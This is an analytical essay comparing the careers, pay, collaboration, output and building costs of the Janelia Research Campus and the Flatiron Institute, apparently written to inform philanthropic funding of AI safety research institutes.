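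An astrophysicist who finishes her PhD in 2027 and gets every renewal would be a fellow until 2030 and an associate until 2036, so it may take her nine years to reach a post without an end date. That is about as long as a postdoc followed by a tenure track at a university, with a similar risk of failing near the end. She does not have to apply for grants, but she still needs one of a limited number of senior places in a building that is nearly full.

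Flatiron has a second ladder for people whose main work is software. It starts with software research fellows, who have the same two-year term and possible third year. The Simons Foundation advertised one such post to improve the programs that process data from the Simons Observatory, a group of telescopes that study the oldest light in the universe. Associate data scientists and data scientists rank above the fellows and usually have a PhD. They write tools and documentation, answer users' questions and fix bugs, and may work with scientists on papers.

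In September 2025, the Flatiron Institute's mathematics center advertised for research scientists and "Research Scientists-Software" together. It offered the same pay for both jobs and asked for the same experience, at least three years for the ordinary grade and 10 to 15 for the senior one. The wording suggests that the software title is a new name for data scientist. Equal pay is better evidence that Flatiron values software than a promise would be, but one advertisement doesn't show how many programmers reach the senior grade.

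Flatiron also hires software engineers. According to the institute, one of these jobs, at its astrophysics center, combines helping the center's scientists with working on Astropy.

### What the posts pay

HHMI advertised a starting salary of $74,200 for postdocs in April 2025 (*Postdoctoral Scientist*). The other Janelia figures below come from HHMI's adverts for Research Specialist II and three other posts (*Research Specialist*, *Data Engineer* and *AI Engineer*).

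| Post | Length | Advertised yearly salary |
|---|---|---|
| Janelia postdoc | One year at a time, up to five | $74,200 |
| Janelia research specialist (two grades) | No tenure | $70,000 to $133,000 |
| Janelia data engineer (three grades) | No tenure | $86,000 to $183,000 |
| Janelia AI engineer (four grades) | No tenure | $96,000 to $300,000 |
| Flatiron research fellow | Two years, possibly a third | $95,000 |
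| Flatiron research scientist, including software | No end date | $155,000 to $215,000 |
| Flatiron senior research scientist, including software | No end date | $250,000 to $315,000 |

Janelia's salary ranges are wide because they leave room for raises. HHMI usually hires people between the bottom and the middle of a range, so an AI engineer in the top grade would probably start at $184,000 to $231,000, much less than AI companies pay.

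Flatiron pays its trainees better than Janelia does. Flatiron Institute's *Flatiron Research Fellow, Center for Computational Astrophysics* (2025) lists a salary of $91,000, 23% more than the starting salary for Janelia's postdocs that year, and the institute raised it to $95,000 for the next round. Living costs in New York offset part of the difference, although some fellows get subsidized housing.

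A new postdoc at Janelia earns less than the minimum salary for a Research Specialist II, and 72% of the midpoint of that salary range. This is close to the three-quarters that The Transmitter gives for American science in general. The specialist has more years of experience, so the gap may be fair, but a postdoc is still cheaper. Janelia's group leaders have less reason to care about that than university professors, because HHMI limits how many scientists they can hire, and a long-term specialist takes up one of those positions just as a postdoc does.

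### When a lab or a program closes

The closures Janelia announced in June 2026 are the first big test of how safe these jobs are. McMurray reports terms only for the leaders of the rodent labs, and Janelia does not seem to have announced any for their staff.

If the six to eight rodent labs are about as large as Janelia's average lab was in 2019, 28 to 37 people work in them besides the leaders, though probably fewer if many of the labs are new. The labs have until about the middle of 2029. Most of the postdocs should manage with that deadline, since HHMI already ties their appointments to one lab's research and limits them to five years. Someone who started in the middle of 2024 can still have the full five years, but someone who started in 2026 gets about three, which is short for experiments on mice.

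Research specialists have more to lose, because they may have expected to stay for decades. A specialist in the middle of the lower grade costs about $88,000 a year before benefits, and a departing leader could use some of her $1 million in transitional funding to keep one. But the specialist would have to move to another city and work on the new university's terms. Those who stay might find a place in the fish project. Someone who writes image-analysis software can probably switch to fish easily, but someone who has spent ten years learning to operate on mice may struggle.

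Janelia says it hired about a fifth of its employees on work visas. These visas generally depend on having an employer, so people who lose their jobs could also have to leave the country.

Staff in the shared teams are safer than staff in labs because they can work for whichever labs remain. This favors moving long-term jobs out of the labs, even if the aim was to keep labs small. Some shared staff are still at risk because their work, such as looking after mice, depends on the animals that Janelia is giving up.

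Flatiron has not closed a center, so nobody knows how it would treat the staff if it did. Its ten-year catalysis initiative will test this, because the Simons Foundation says research scientist posts there have no term limit. A chemist who takes one in 2026 has an open-ended job in a unit that should end in 2034. The institute could move her to the quantum physics center, much as it moved Chklovskii's group from biology to neuroscience, but it has not said publicly that it will.

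### Where people went

Janelia reports that about 40% of its former postdocs went on to faculty or group leader posts, compared with about 10% nationally. Others went into industry, government, finance, regulation, law and publishing.

The gap is probably real, but it doesn't measure what Janelia adds. Its postdocs competed for places at a famous and well-funded institute, so many would have had good prospects elsewhere. The national figure also looks low next to Offord's 15%, even though Offord's figure covers all biology PhDs, including those who never wanted an academic job. Janelia's rate would still be more than double that 15%. A fairer comparison would be with postdocs in the labs of HHMI's university investigators, who also passed a tough selection and were well funded. HHMI employs those investigators, so it could probably collect the data.

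The number may also be old. An undated Janelia leaflet, written when HHMI was still looking for its second research area, already gave 41%.

Janelia works hard for this result, partly because its rules make it difficult. Postdocs there don't write grant applications, so Janelia runs a workshop on writing them. They have no teaching duties, so it pays up to $3,000 a year toward travel and fees for those invited to teach a course elsewhere. It also offers six weeks of coaching on the chalk talk, the part of a faculty interview where candidates explain their planned research at a blackboard.

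Like a university, Janelia trains more postdocs than it can promote and depends on other employers to hire the rest. It has about 95 postdocs, who may each stay for up to five years, so at least 19 must leave in an average year. Even at its planned size of 60 group leaders, the campus would have needed only about four new ones a year. At Janelia's own rate, about eight of the 19 would become lab heads somewhere. Janelia does not report how many of its postdocs became staff scientists, there or elsewhere, although Rubin and O'Shea recommend this career for people who don't want a lab.

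The evidence on where group leaders go after Janelia is limited to individual cases. For example, Gwyneth Card and Tzumin Lee became HHMI investigators at universities, and Viren Jain went to Google. HHMI does not seem to have published how many leaders have left since 2006 or where they all went, which a scientist deciding whether to give up a tenured job for Janelia would want to know.

One Janelia lab's *Alumni* page begins with three assistant professors, at the University of Alberta, Johns Hopkins and the Cleveland Clinic, and a research director at a biotech company in Shanghai. Lists like this show that people can move to a university or a company, but labs have little reason to advertise those who struggled.

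Flatiron does not seem to publish even the percentage of its former fellows who still have research jobs. The institute had only 60 scientists when it opened and has employed fellows for about a decade, so counting former fellows by employer would not take long. Without that count, applicants can compare Flatiron's salary and computers with a university's, but not the odds of still having a research job five years later.

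## Location, students and the range of views on a campus

A Flatiron fellow whose appointment ends can apply to NYU, Columbia and several other universities without leaving New York, while someone who leaves Janelia usually has to move. HHMI put Janelia on a former farm partly to keep its scientists away from the habits of universities. Few students or outsiders drop in, so HHMI pays to bring them there.

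### How the donors chose their sites

Rubin and O'Shea list "geographical separation" among the features that insulate Janelia from academic culture. But HHMI bought the land in 2000, a year before it decided to establish the campus. HHMI's leaders had been sketching the idea since 1999, so they may have wanted distance from the start, but the site had other attractions, including its 281 acres and its location a short drive from HHMI's headquarters in Chevy Chase, Maryland.

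Janelia Research Campus now presents its site as well connected, with the National Institutes of Health, Georgetown and Johns Hopkins nearby and Dulles airport 11 miles away. Ashburn is close enough for a planned visit but too far for a colleague from Washington to come over for a lunchtime talk.

The Simons Foundation chose Manhattan for a simpler reason. Its own offices were there, and it took space in the building across the street. "It seemed like the best place to do it was right here," Jim Simons told Williams. The foundation's leaders also hoped the institute would become a hub for computational science and work with nearby universities. An office building suits computational scientists, who mainly need desks and access to computers. Janelia has 760,000 square feet of buildings, with animal rooms and a floor that protects microscopes from vibration, and would have been far harder to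 fit into Manhattan.

### What distance does to collaboration

Thomas Allen of MIT studied how often engineers in research laboratories talked to each other about technical matters. In *Managing the Flow of Technology* (1977), he reported that the chance of two people talking at least once a week fell steeply with the distance between their desks and was very low beyond about 50 meters. Janelia's main building is nearly 300 meters long, so people at opposite ends could easily remain strangers. HHMI tried to prevent this with a cafeteria, afternoon tea, a pub and common stockrooms, where it hoped people would have productive "collisions".

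Allen could not tell whether sitting close together made people talk or whether people sat together because they already had reason to talk. Christian Catalini's *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (2018) addressed this problem by studying the Jussieu campus in Paris. The campus had to relocate its laboratories during asbestos removal and placed them largely according to available space. Labs that became neighbors were 3.5 times as likely to start collaborating. The effect came mostly from pairs that would otherwise have had trouble finding each other. Neighboring labs that were moved apart did not collaborate any less.

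So being close seems to matter most for the first meeting, which can be short. For *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (2017), Boudreau, Brady and colleagues ran an experiment at Harvard Medical School in which they randomly assigned researchers interested in the same grant to 90-minute sessions where they shared information about their work. Two people in the same session were 75% more likely to apply for the grant together than two people in different sessions, though the baseline chance for any given pair was small.

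*Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas* (Yiling Lin, Carl Benedikt Frey and Lingfei Wu, 2023) analyzed 20 million papers and 4 million patents. The share of papers that counted as disruptive fell from about 28% for teams in one place to about 22% for teams spread over more than 600 kilometers. Members of remote teams were less likely to conceive a project together and more likely to share its later, technical stages. The study relies on the disputed disruption index, and people do not form remote teams at random. Still, the division of labor fits the fly maps, since Princeton, Cambridge and paid contractors could share the correction of FlyWire because the job had clear rules and everyone could see the same images.

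In *The effect of co-location on human communication networks*, Carmody, Mazzarello and colleagues (2022) followed the emails of MIT researchers during the pandemic. Over 18 months, the lack of shared workplaces eliminated more than 4,800 weak ties, which are contacts between people whose circles otherwise barely overlap. Some of these ties returned when people came back to campus for part of the week.

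None of this shows that having good colleagues nearby makes a scientist more productive. Fabian Waldinger tested for that effect in *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), using the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists in 1933. He compared physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed in German departments that lost colleagues with those in departments that lost few or none. Even losing very distinguished colleagues did not reduce the output of those who remained. German departments of the 1930s worked differently from Janelia, but his result is a reason not to assume that bringing excellent scientists together will make them all more productive.

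### Housing, visitors and joint posts

Janelia had 195 apartments and townhouses by 2019, enough for more than a quarter of the people working there, and planned about 100 more. Its childcare center takes infants and has no waiting list. Conference visitors stay in the guest house.

HHMI also planned for longer visits, in which an outside scientist could bring a few members of her group and stay for a few weeks to several years. According to HHMI's *Putting Janelia on the Map* (2011), 100 of the little over 250 scientists on campus that year were visitors, and they came from 15 countries. If the number is right, about two in five of the scientists there were visitors, so the campus does not seem to have been isolated. HHMI does not seem to have published a later count, although in October 2026 Janelia was still inviting people to its conferences, visitor program and public lectures.

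These programs do more to relieve loneliness than to broaden the range of views researchers encounter. Janelia's conferences are small and highly specialized, so a fly neuroscientist who attends one mostly meets people who already care about her subject and is unlikely to meet an economist or a chemist with an unusual idea.

Outsiders can attend talks at Flatiron, and the Simons Foundation's *SF Events* lists free public lectures on subjects from black holes to randomness. Joint posts with universities probably do more to connect the campus with outsiders. SueYeon Chung, who joined the neuroscience center with a post at NYU, said in the Simons Foundation's *SueYeon Chung and Alex Williams Join CCN as Project Leaders* (2022) that having Flatiron alongside NYU's experimental and theory groups was "truly a theorist's dream". She had only just been hired, so her comment helps explain why people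 come but is not evidence of how well the arrangement works. The CUNY Graduate Center's *Asst Prof in Cognitive Neuroscience, joint CUNY-CCN position* offers a tenure-track professor half the usual teaching and a visiting post at Flatiron.

Joint posts reduce the benefits of proximity, because someone who divides her time between Flatiron and a university is away from Flatiron's lunch table for much of the week. The institute is stricter with its fellows and says they may work from home only one day a week.

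Janelia probably did not need to be so far away. Two scientists HHMI recruited from universities praised it in HHMI's annual report soon after they arrived. The evolutionary biologist David Stern said he could barely find an hour a day for the lab at Princeton and now spent most of the day in the lab. Tamir Gonen, a structural biologist from the University of Washington, liked no longer knowing what he would be doing in two or three years. These benefits come from Janelia's money and its rules on teaching and lab size, which would work just as well in a city. HHMI took most of those rules from the LMB, which is in Cambridge.

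### Few students

Universities get a new class of PhD students every autumn. These students learn a field from the beginning, ask why people do things a certain way, and have not yet built a reputation on the answer. Janelia had about 19 PhD students in its 41 labs in 2019, so at least half the labs had none. Another 12 visiting graduate or medical students had spent a year or more at Janelia since it opened.

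Janelia's *Joint Graduate Program Alumni* now lists 28 PhDs, compared with the 23 that partner universities had awarded by 2019:

| University that awarded the PhD | 2012–2016 | 2017–2018 | 2019–2023 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 8 | 7 | 2 | 17 |
| Chicago | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Johns Hopkins | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| All | 10 | 12 | 6 | 28 |

The number fell by half after 2018, although the later period is more than twice as long. The list may be incomplete, since more than six of the 19 students in 2019 should have graduated by the end of 2023, unless many belonged to other programs. The list includes nobody who finished after 2023.

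Some of these students contributed a great deal to Janelia's science. Zhihao Zheng, who received his PhD from Johns Hopkins in 2018, was the first author of the paper that published the images used to build FlyWire. Martin Peek worked in Gwyneth Card's lab, where he studied how flies escape. James Phillips, who received his PhD from Cambridge in 2018, later advised the British prime minister on science and argued for setting up similar laboratories in Britain. His support for more places like Janelia is good evidence that people can thrive there, though students who disliked it have had less reason to write about it.

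Janelia's *Joint Graduate Programs* lists only programs with Johns Hopkins, the nearest of the three universities, even though Cambridge awarded most of the degrees. Under Janelia's 2023–24 terms, students spend their first year at Hopkins and get free housing at Janelia while they try out labs there. Relying on one nearby partner is simpler, but it means a single university's admissions committee now decides who can become a student at Janelia.

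Flatiron does not award degrees either. Its astrophysics center employs PhD students from anywhere in the world for about four and a half months. The Simons Foundation's *2026 Flatiron Institute Center for Computational Astrophysics Pre-Doctoral Program How to Apply* (2026) lists the salary as $60,000 a year, or about $22,500 for a stay. Students need a mentor at the center and their own supervisor's permission, and they work on a project separate from their thesis. The center particularly encourages applications from students who have little access to computing or mentors at home.

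According to the Simons Foundation's *Flatiron Institute Center for Computational Astrophysics Pre-Doctoral Program FAQ*, these students get priority for apartments in a building the foundation owns half a mile away. They get breakfast and lunch every weekday and must spend most of their working time in the office. The foundation recommends that the student and mentor talk to the home supervisor every month.

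Four and a half months is too short to train a scientist, but Catalini's results suggest it is long enough to start a collaboration that continues after the student goes home. Flatiron can also work with students for longer through its joint posts. Diptarka Hait, for example, works on catalysis at Flatiron and is an assistant professor of chemistry at Columbia, where he can supervise PhD students.

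### Subjects chosen by one management

In 2004, C&EN compared the staff Rubin wanted for Janelia to a "scientific Noah's Ark", with every kind of expertise. HHMI largely achieved this. Harvard Magazine reported that physicists, computational scientists and chemists outnumbered biologists when the campus opened, but they were all there to work on brains and imaging. Flatiron is closer to the reverse, with one broad method applied to subjects from galaxies to proteins.

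Both arrangements can narrow what people think is worth doing. At Flatiron, everyone has reason to believe that a problem needs better computation, but a joint professor hears other views at her university. Janelia's scientists get their money, reviews and research topics from HHMI, while a university scientist has to convince a grant committee every few years. Rubin objected that such committees are too conservative, which may be true, but they also give scientists an outside opinion of their plans.

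HHMI has tried to widen Janelia's research interests. In 2011 it announced three new disciplines: structural biology, the evolution and development of the nervous system, and neuronal cell biology. Stern and Gonen were to anchor the first two. But by 2019, Rubin and O'Shea were describing Janelia's established strengths as the two areas it had started with. Janelia's October 2026 list of 47 labs includes neither Stern's nor Gonen's.

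Rubin and O'Shea wrote that they did "not claim unusual ability to recognize areas worthy of pursuit", and they proposed open competitions to bring in outside ideas. HHMI's leaders then chose the transparent fish without holding a competition. The choice also commits the campus to one view of how to study the brain. Rubin told TPR that to understand the brain as a whole, "you really need to see all the neurons firing at once". Many neuroscientists make progress by studying one part of the brain in detail, and fewer of them will now work at Janelia.

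The people who have to leave because of that decision would not criticize it under their own names. One of them told McMurray that HHMI's leaders "can just change their mind at any moment". Those who stay have more to lose by objecting, since HHMI will decide whether they get a transfer ticket. HHMI is also the landlord for the quarter or so who live on campus, and may provide their childcare. Janelia hopes its scientists will tell each other frankly when a problem is not worth studying, but that is harder when their employer has just chosen the problem. Disagreement should be less risky at Flatiron, where many senior scientists have a second employer, though accounts by people who left unhappy are hard to find for either campus.

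Rubin and O'Shea argue that small labs work only because they share a subject. They say that concentrating on a few hard problems encouraged collaboration and allowed small labs to thrive. A lab of four can study fly vision because the lab down the corridor builds microscopes, another makes the genetic tools, and all of them use the same animal. Janelia quotes Harald Hess, who builds microscopes there, calling his colleague Michael Reiser the "perfect customer" for Hess's films of the part of the fly's brain that processes vision. If those 47 labs worked on unrelated subjects, the shared staff would have to support 47 kinds of experiment, and most group leaders would have nobody nearby who needed their results.

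The argument is convincing, and Catalini's study supports it, but he also found that as the Paris labs that became neighbors worked together more, they grew more alike in the subjects they studied and the papers they cited, while labs that moved apart diverged. So the closeness that makes a small lab effective probably also narrows its interests, and conferences and free apartments can only slow this. Similar complaints about shared offices for alignment researchers probably have the same cause.

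The narrowing matters less when many other people are working on the same subject. HHMI spends most of its money outside Janelia, much of it on university investigators who follow their own ideas. If Janelia's leaders are wrong about the fish, thousands of neuroscientists are still studying mice, flies and people. A campus that employed a large share of its field would not have this protection from its managers' mistakes.

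## What the two campuses produced and how it can be measured

Rubin and O'Shea wrote in 2019 that, from HHMI's point of view, Janelia had been highly successful. They ran the campus and the philanthropy, so their opinion is well informed but not independent. An outsider could check it in four ways: count the papers and citations, count the other laboratories that use the tools, look at the scientists' prizes and later jobs, or apply the deletion test. Each method misses something, and they can give conflicting results.

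### Papers and citations

Janelia counted 1,050 publications in its first ten years. More recent totals vary by database. COKI's *Janelia Research Campus*, a page of open-access statistics, lists 4,100 publications from 2002 to 2025, with 436,000 citations. Exaly lists 2,000 peer-reviewed articles with 194,100 citations, or 2,800 documents of all kinds with 275,300. The totals differ by more than a factor of two, but all three counts average roughly 100 citations per publication, so the average is probably safer to quote than the total.

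A few very successful papers can raise an average. The three on GCaMP averaged about 1,200 citations each by 2019. Citations also follow reputation. Grant's *The HHMI Bump* reports on a comparison of more than 3,600 papers by 424 HHMI investigators with an equal number of other papers. Papers the investigators published just before their appointment received 12% more citations than expected. Those papers were already in print, so HHMI's money could not have improved them. Janelia's scientists also work for HHMI and may get a similar boost.

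The choice of which outputs to count can also affect which way of funding research looks better. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's biomedical research agency, employs scientists in its own laboratories and gives grants to universities. *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants* uses data on 1,594 in-house and 97,054 outside awards from 2009 to 2019, and reports that the outside awards produced more papers and citations per dollar, while the in-house awards had more influence per dollar on later clinical work. Universities may pay part of the cost of NIH-funded research, which would make grants look cheaper than they are.

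Janelia would probably look expensive if judged by cost per publication. Ten years at its opening budget of $80 million a year comes to about $760,000 per publication, and its project teams mainly produce things other than papers.

### Tools that other laboratories use

Rubin and O'Shea base much of their case on tools. By 2019 Janelia had sent more than 5,600 samples of its new fluorescent dyes to over 900 laboratories. Biologists attach these dyes to proteins to make them visible under a microscope. Rubin and O'Shea report that Janelia had also granted over 270 research or open-source hardware licenses for its instruments and given detailed plans to people who wanted to build their own. Companies were selling, or preparing to sell, four of its microscopes.

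The fly lines reached even more laboratories. Fly biologists often want to switch on a gene in only one type of nerve cell. Janelia's GAL4 lines are strains of fly that make GAL4, a yeast protein, only in particular cells. Biologists mate them with flies carrying a gene that only GAL4 can switch on, and in the offspring the gene is active only in those cells. The Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center in Indiana had sent Janelia's lines to 1,500 laboratories, and Addgene had sent out the related plasmids over 2,700 times.

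These numbers are better evidence of usefulness than citations, because a laboratory has little reason to order a fly strain it doesn't intend to use. But they count shipments, so a laboratory that tried a dye once counts as much as one that depends on it, and a laboratory that bought the dye from a company isn't counted. The numbers also can't show what the 900 laboratories would have done otherwise. Some would have used another dye that was nearly as good, and others would have dropped the experiment. HHMI could survey a random sample of them, but it does not seem to have published such a survey.

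Shipping records also leave out discoveries. The endoplasmic reticulum is a network of membranes inside the cell, and biologists thought parts of it were smooth sheets. In 2016 Jennifer Lippincott-Schwartz, Eric Betzig and Harald Hess contributed to a paper showing that these parts were dense meshes of tiny tubes. Lippincott-Schwartz had recently moved to Janelia from NIH. She first used Betzig's light microscopes, and when the journal's reviewers also asked for electron microscopy, Hess's ion-beam microscope provided it quickly, according to Janelia. This is good evidence that putting biologists beside tool-builders can produce ideas as well as tools, though she had already collaborated with Hess as a visitor.

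### The credit for Betzig's Nobel Prize

Janelia says its scientists have developed "Nobel Prize-winning imaging technologies" since HHMI created the campus. Betzig was a group leader there when he shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Stefan Hell and William Moerner for super-resolution fluorescence microscopy, but he did most of the prize-winning work before Janelia had a building.

An ordinary light microscope shows each glowing molecule as a blurred spot about 0.2 micrometers wide, so molecules closer together than that can't be told apart. Betzig's method, photoactivated localization microscopy (PALM), avoids this by using fluorescent proteins that stay dark until violet light switches them on.

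1. Very weak violet light switches on a few scattered molecules, whose spots don't overlap.
2. A computer finds the center of each spot, which it can do far more precisely than the width of the spot.
3. Those molecules burn out, and the microscope switches on a few others. It repeats this 10,000 to 20,000 times.
4. The computer plots all the centers on one image, which shows details as small as 20 nanometers.

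In his Nobel lecture, *Single Molecules, Cells, and Super-Resolution Optics*, Betzig (2014) calculates that 20-nanometer detail requires picking out one molecule from about 500 that could be glowing in the same place. He had published the general idea in 1995, after leaving Bell Labs, but knew no practical way to separate that many molecules. In April 2005 he and Hess, a friend from Bell Labs, were both out of work when they visited Florida State University and learned about the switchable proteins.

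| Date | What happened | Where | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| By September 2005 | Betzig and Hess built the microscope | Hess's living room in La Jolla, California | They put in $25,000 each |
| September 2005 | They moved it to Lippincott-Schwartz's laboratory | NIH | NIH, later with HHMI |
| October 2005 | Betzig joined HHMI's payroll | NIH | HHMI |
| Early 2006 | The team had images with 20-nanometer detail | NIH | NIH and HHMI |
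| August 2006 | *Science* published the paper | | |
| October 2006 | Janelia opened | Ashburn, Virginia | HHMI |

Most of these dates come from Betzig's autobiography for the Nobel Foundation, *Eric Betzig*. Lippincott-Schwartz and her postdoc George Patterson had developed one of the switchable proteins, and Patterson prepared the cells. According to NIH's *Eric Betzig's Nobel Prize*, Lippincott-Schwartz and a colleague found money for microscope parts in an AIDS research program, and HHMI contributed funds after hiring the two men.

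NIH calls the prize a homegrown success, and Nokia, which now owns Bell Labs, points to the single-molecule experiments Betzig did there in the early 1990s. Both have a better claim to the invention than Janelia does. HHMI had paid Betzig for about five months when the team submitted the paper in March 2006, and Betzig and Hess themselves licensed PALM to the microscope maker Zeiss in 2007, according to National Inventors Hall of Fame's *2024 Fact Sheet Eric Betzig* (2024). Counting prizes by the winner's employer on the day of the announcement would miss all of this, and would also leave out Hess, who did not share the prize although Betzig said it was as much Hess's as his own.

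Janelia deserves credit for the hiring. Before the PALM paper came out, Rubin hired two men who had not published a paper in ten years. Rubin and O'Shea later wrote that Janelia had hired "brilliant misfits" who would have been unlikely to thrive as university faculty, and Betzig thinks he would have done less well in an ordinary academic career.

Betzig also suspects that the lattice light-sheet microscope will turn out to be his best invention. It lights up one thin layer of a cell at a time, which protects the rest of the cell from damage. He had worked out much of the theory by 2005 but had no laboratory. At Janelia he heard a visitor, Ernst Stelzer, describe microscopes that use a sheet of light, and his group began to make a thinner sheet by sweeping a narrow beam across the sample. They then split the light into seven parallel beams and found, to their surprise, that the same energy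 did much less damage. When they used still more beams at certain spacings, the stray light around each beam canceled out, as the 2005 theory had predicted.

Betzig's postdocs built the microscopes, and over 30 other research groups worked with them before he published the method in 2014. His group averaged three postdocs and never had more than five, and he has never written a grant application. Betzig's account of his own success can't show that Janelia's rules work in general, but the lattice microscope depended on the small lab, the visiting speaker and the internal money much more clearly than PALM did.

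Prizes are also a poor measure of how much people have learned from a tool. Betzig said in his Nobel lecture that super-resolution imaging of living cells had produced "very little in terms of, I'd say, real biology learned". Postdocs' later jobs are no better a measure, because Janelia chooses postdocs who already show promise.

### The deletion test

Betzig and Hess worked around the clock on PALM because they thought, correctly, that the idea was "ripe and in the air". In 2006 Xiaowei Zhuang's group at Harvard published a very similar method called STORM, and Samuel Hess at the University of Maine published another. Robin Hochstrasser's group published a third approach that doesn't need switchable proteins. HHMI's announcement of the prize mentions Zhuang's and Samuel Hess's methods. Without PALM, biologists would probably have had an equivalent tool within months, so it fails the deletion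 test whichever institution gets the credit. The lattice microscope has a better chance of passing because its inventor had a detailed theory but no laboratory in which to test it.

It is more useful to estimate how many years later the work would have been done elsewhere than to ask whether it would have been done at all. GCaMP6 and the hemibrain probably arrived some years early. But the estimates at Janelia have come from its own managers. In *Building genetic tools in Drosophila research*, Rubin said in 2016 that he wanted Janelia to do science "that would be unlikely to happen elsewhere" and found the first ten years very encouraging. By 2026 he thought two whole research areas had failed to do such science.

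A funder can get outside evidence by tracking the applicants it rejected. NIH did this for its Pioneer Award, which gives scientists five years of generous funding for research that other funders would be unlikely to support. Of the rejected applicants, 80% did at least part of the research anyway and 24% did all of it, according to Nintil, a blog about science funding. HHMI could do the same with the semi-finalists who lost to 4D Cellular Physiology, since enough time has passed to see how many of their projects went ahead at universities.

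Even a project that passes may be a poor use of money, because the same money could have paid for something better.

### Sixty more investigators

In 2001, HHMI considered adding 60 university investigators to its existing 300 instead of building Janelia. Nintil puts the cost of an investigator at about $1 million a year, and HHMI spent about $1.5 million on each in 2007, so 60 more would have cost $60 million to $90 million a year. Janelia's opening budget was within that range, excluding the cost of the buildings.

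HHMI's investigators are strong competition. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) followed scientists whom HHMI had appointed between 1993 and 1995. According to MIT News, they compared 73 investigators with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes and 92 who held a selective NIH award. The economists used each scientist's record to estimate how likely HHMI was to appoint them, gave more weight to the comparison scientists who most resembled HHMI's choices, and compared how the groups' work changed after the appointments.

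HHMI's investigators published 39% more papers than the prizewinners and 96% more papers among the most cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, which suggests they were taking bigger risks. But Nintil points out that a second estimation method cuts the 96% to 43%, and that before their appointments the investigators had already published more than twice as many top-1% papers as the comparison group. HHMI interviews its candidates, so it may spot talent that a publication record doesn't show. Some of the gain probably comes from the people HHMI selects rather than from its funding.

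Rubin and O'Shea argue that many of Janelia's major achievements, such as tested tools and large collaborations, were things HHMI investigators don't generally pursue. The argument is convincing for the fly maps but weaker for microscopes, since Zhuang was an HHMI investigator when her group invented STORM.

To find out which was the better use of the money, somebody would need to know:

- who the extra 60 investigators would have been, which HHMI could estimate from candidates who narrowly missed appointment in the years when Janelia was hiring;
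- what those candidates achieved without HHMI, and how much an appointment typically adds;
- what Janelia's recruits would have achieved if they had stayed where they were;
- how much Janelia's tools sped up work in other laboratories;
- the full cost of both options, including the buildings.

They would also need a common way to score a paper and a fly strain. NIH's evaluation of the Pioneer Award is a partial model, in which 94 experts rated 1,923 papers by award winners, finalists, HHMI investigators and ordinary grant holders. The experts rated the Pioneers' work more highly than that of similar scientists on ordinary grants, and HHMI investigators' work slightly higher still. But the same money spent on ordinary grants would have bought about twice as many papers, and usually more citations in total. A funder's verdict would therefore depend on whether it wants a few exceptional papers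 or the most research for its money.

HHMI probably holds much of this information, but no one seems to have published the comparison. No independent bibliometric or economic study of Janelia seems to exist beyond the database counts. Pierre Azoulay and Danielle Li wrote in *Scientific Grant Funding* (2020) that they knew of no empirical evidence on whether in-house research or outside grants work better. The later NIH comparison helps, but NIH's laboratories are part of the government and have their own rules on pay and promotion. There is also little research on the economic returns of those laboratories, according to *The Real Returns on NIH's Intramural Research* in Issues in Science and Technology, although NIH spends about $5 billion a year on them.

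So the claim that Janelia was a good investment is HHMI's assessment of itself. The shipping figures show that many outsiders wanted its tools, but they can't show that 60 more investigators would have done less. Rubin and O'Shea admitted that the importance of the tools would not be clear for another decade, and that comparing them with academic work would be difficult even then. HHMI decided to reorganize the campus after seven years.

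### Flatiron's tools and its ideas

Flatiron looks strongest when judged by its tools, because scientists elsewhere rely on FINUFFT, CaImAn and other codes that its staff maintain.

It is harder to credit Flatiron with ideas than with software. Barnett's 2020 proof about the error of his kernel is a real mathematical result, but he proved it to support a tool. Polymathic AI's models fall between tools and ideas, because a model that predicts how a fluid will move doesn't by itself explain why. Theories also fare worse than software under the deletion test. Simoncelli, for example, was already an established professor at NYU before he became a director at Flatiron, and he would presumably have kept developing ideas there. A theorist mostly needs time, colleagues and a computer, which a good university can provide, whereas few universities will pay three people to maintain Fourier transform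 software.

Joint posts make the counting harder still, because a paper or prize from someone who works at both Flatiron and Columbia belongs to both institutions. Without figures on Flatiron's former fellows, their careers can't be used as a measure either.

The Simons Foundation has people who could count its papers. One of its data analysts, Dennis Vasquez Montes, compiled the citation data for The Transmitter's *What are the most-cited neuroscience papers from the past 30 years?* (2025). Such rankings can be odd, and the top two papers in this one describe a computer program that plays the board game Go. He drew on papers from 12 leading journals, mostly in biology and general science, and a list like that would miss much of Flatiron's mathematics and software.

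It is unclear whether anyone independent has evaluated Flatiron. Much of the public praise, such as Lanusse's and Genel's, comes from people with a stake in the institute. A more useful check would be to ask the developers whose programs call FINUFFT what they would use if Flatiron stopped maintaining it, and how long switching would take.

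## What the campuses cost, set against AI safety philanthropy

HHMI's accounts show how much it borrowed to build Janelia but not how much it spends to run the campus, which makes it hard to compare Janelia with funding 60 more university investigators.

### What HHMI paid for the buildings

Virginia Living's *Brave New World* reports that HHMI paid $53.7 million for Janelia's land in December 2000 and received a large and controversial tax break from the county. In February 2003 HHMI borrowed $500 million to build the campus, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025). C&EN also called Janelia a $500 million campus two years before it opened, so the final cost may have been different.

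HHMI has kept building since then. It borrowed $23 million in 2009, $33 million in 2013 and $52 million in 2019 for three apartment buildings with 247 units in total. In 2022 it borrowed another $160 million, using $40 million to refinance older debt and reserving the rest for research and support space. At the end of August 2025, $67 million of that loan was still in a trust account.

American consumer prices have risen by roughly 80% since 2003, so the original $500 million would be about $900 million in 2026 dollars. With the land and the later loans, the total is about $1.3 billion.

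Borrowing was cheaper for HHMI than selling investments to pay for all this. It pays about 2.5% a year on the $500 million, or $12.6 million, and doesn't have to repay the loan until 2038. In the year to August 2025 its investments returned $3.1 billion, about 12% of what it owned at the start of the year. Few years are that good, but borrowing would still be cheaper at half that return.

A new charity could not easily do the same. Holders of most of HHMI's bonds can ask for their money back on a week's notice, and if no other buyer takes the bonds, HHMI has to pay. It could accept that risk on $716 million of debt because it had $11.5 billion it could turn into cash within a year. An alignment campus funded by one donor's yearly gifts would have to rent, or ask the donor to buy a building.

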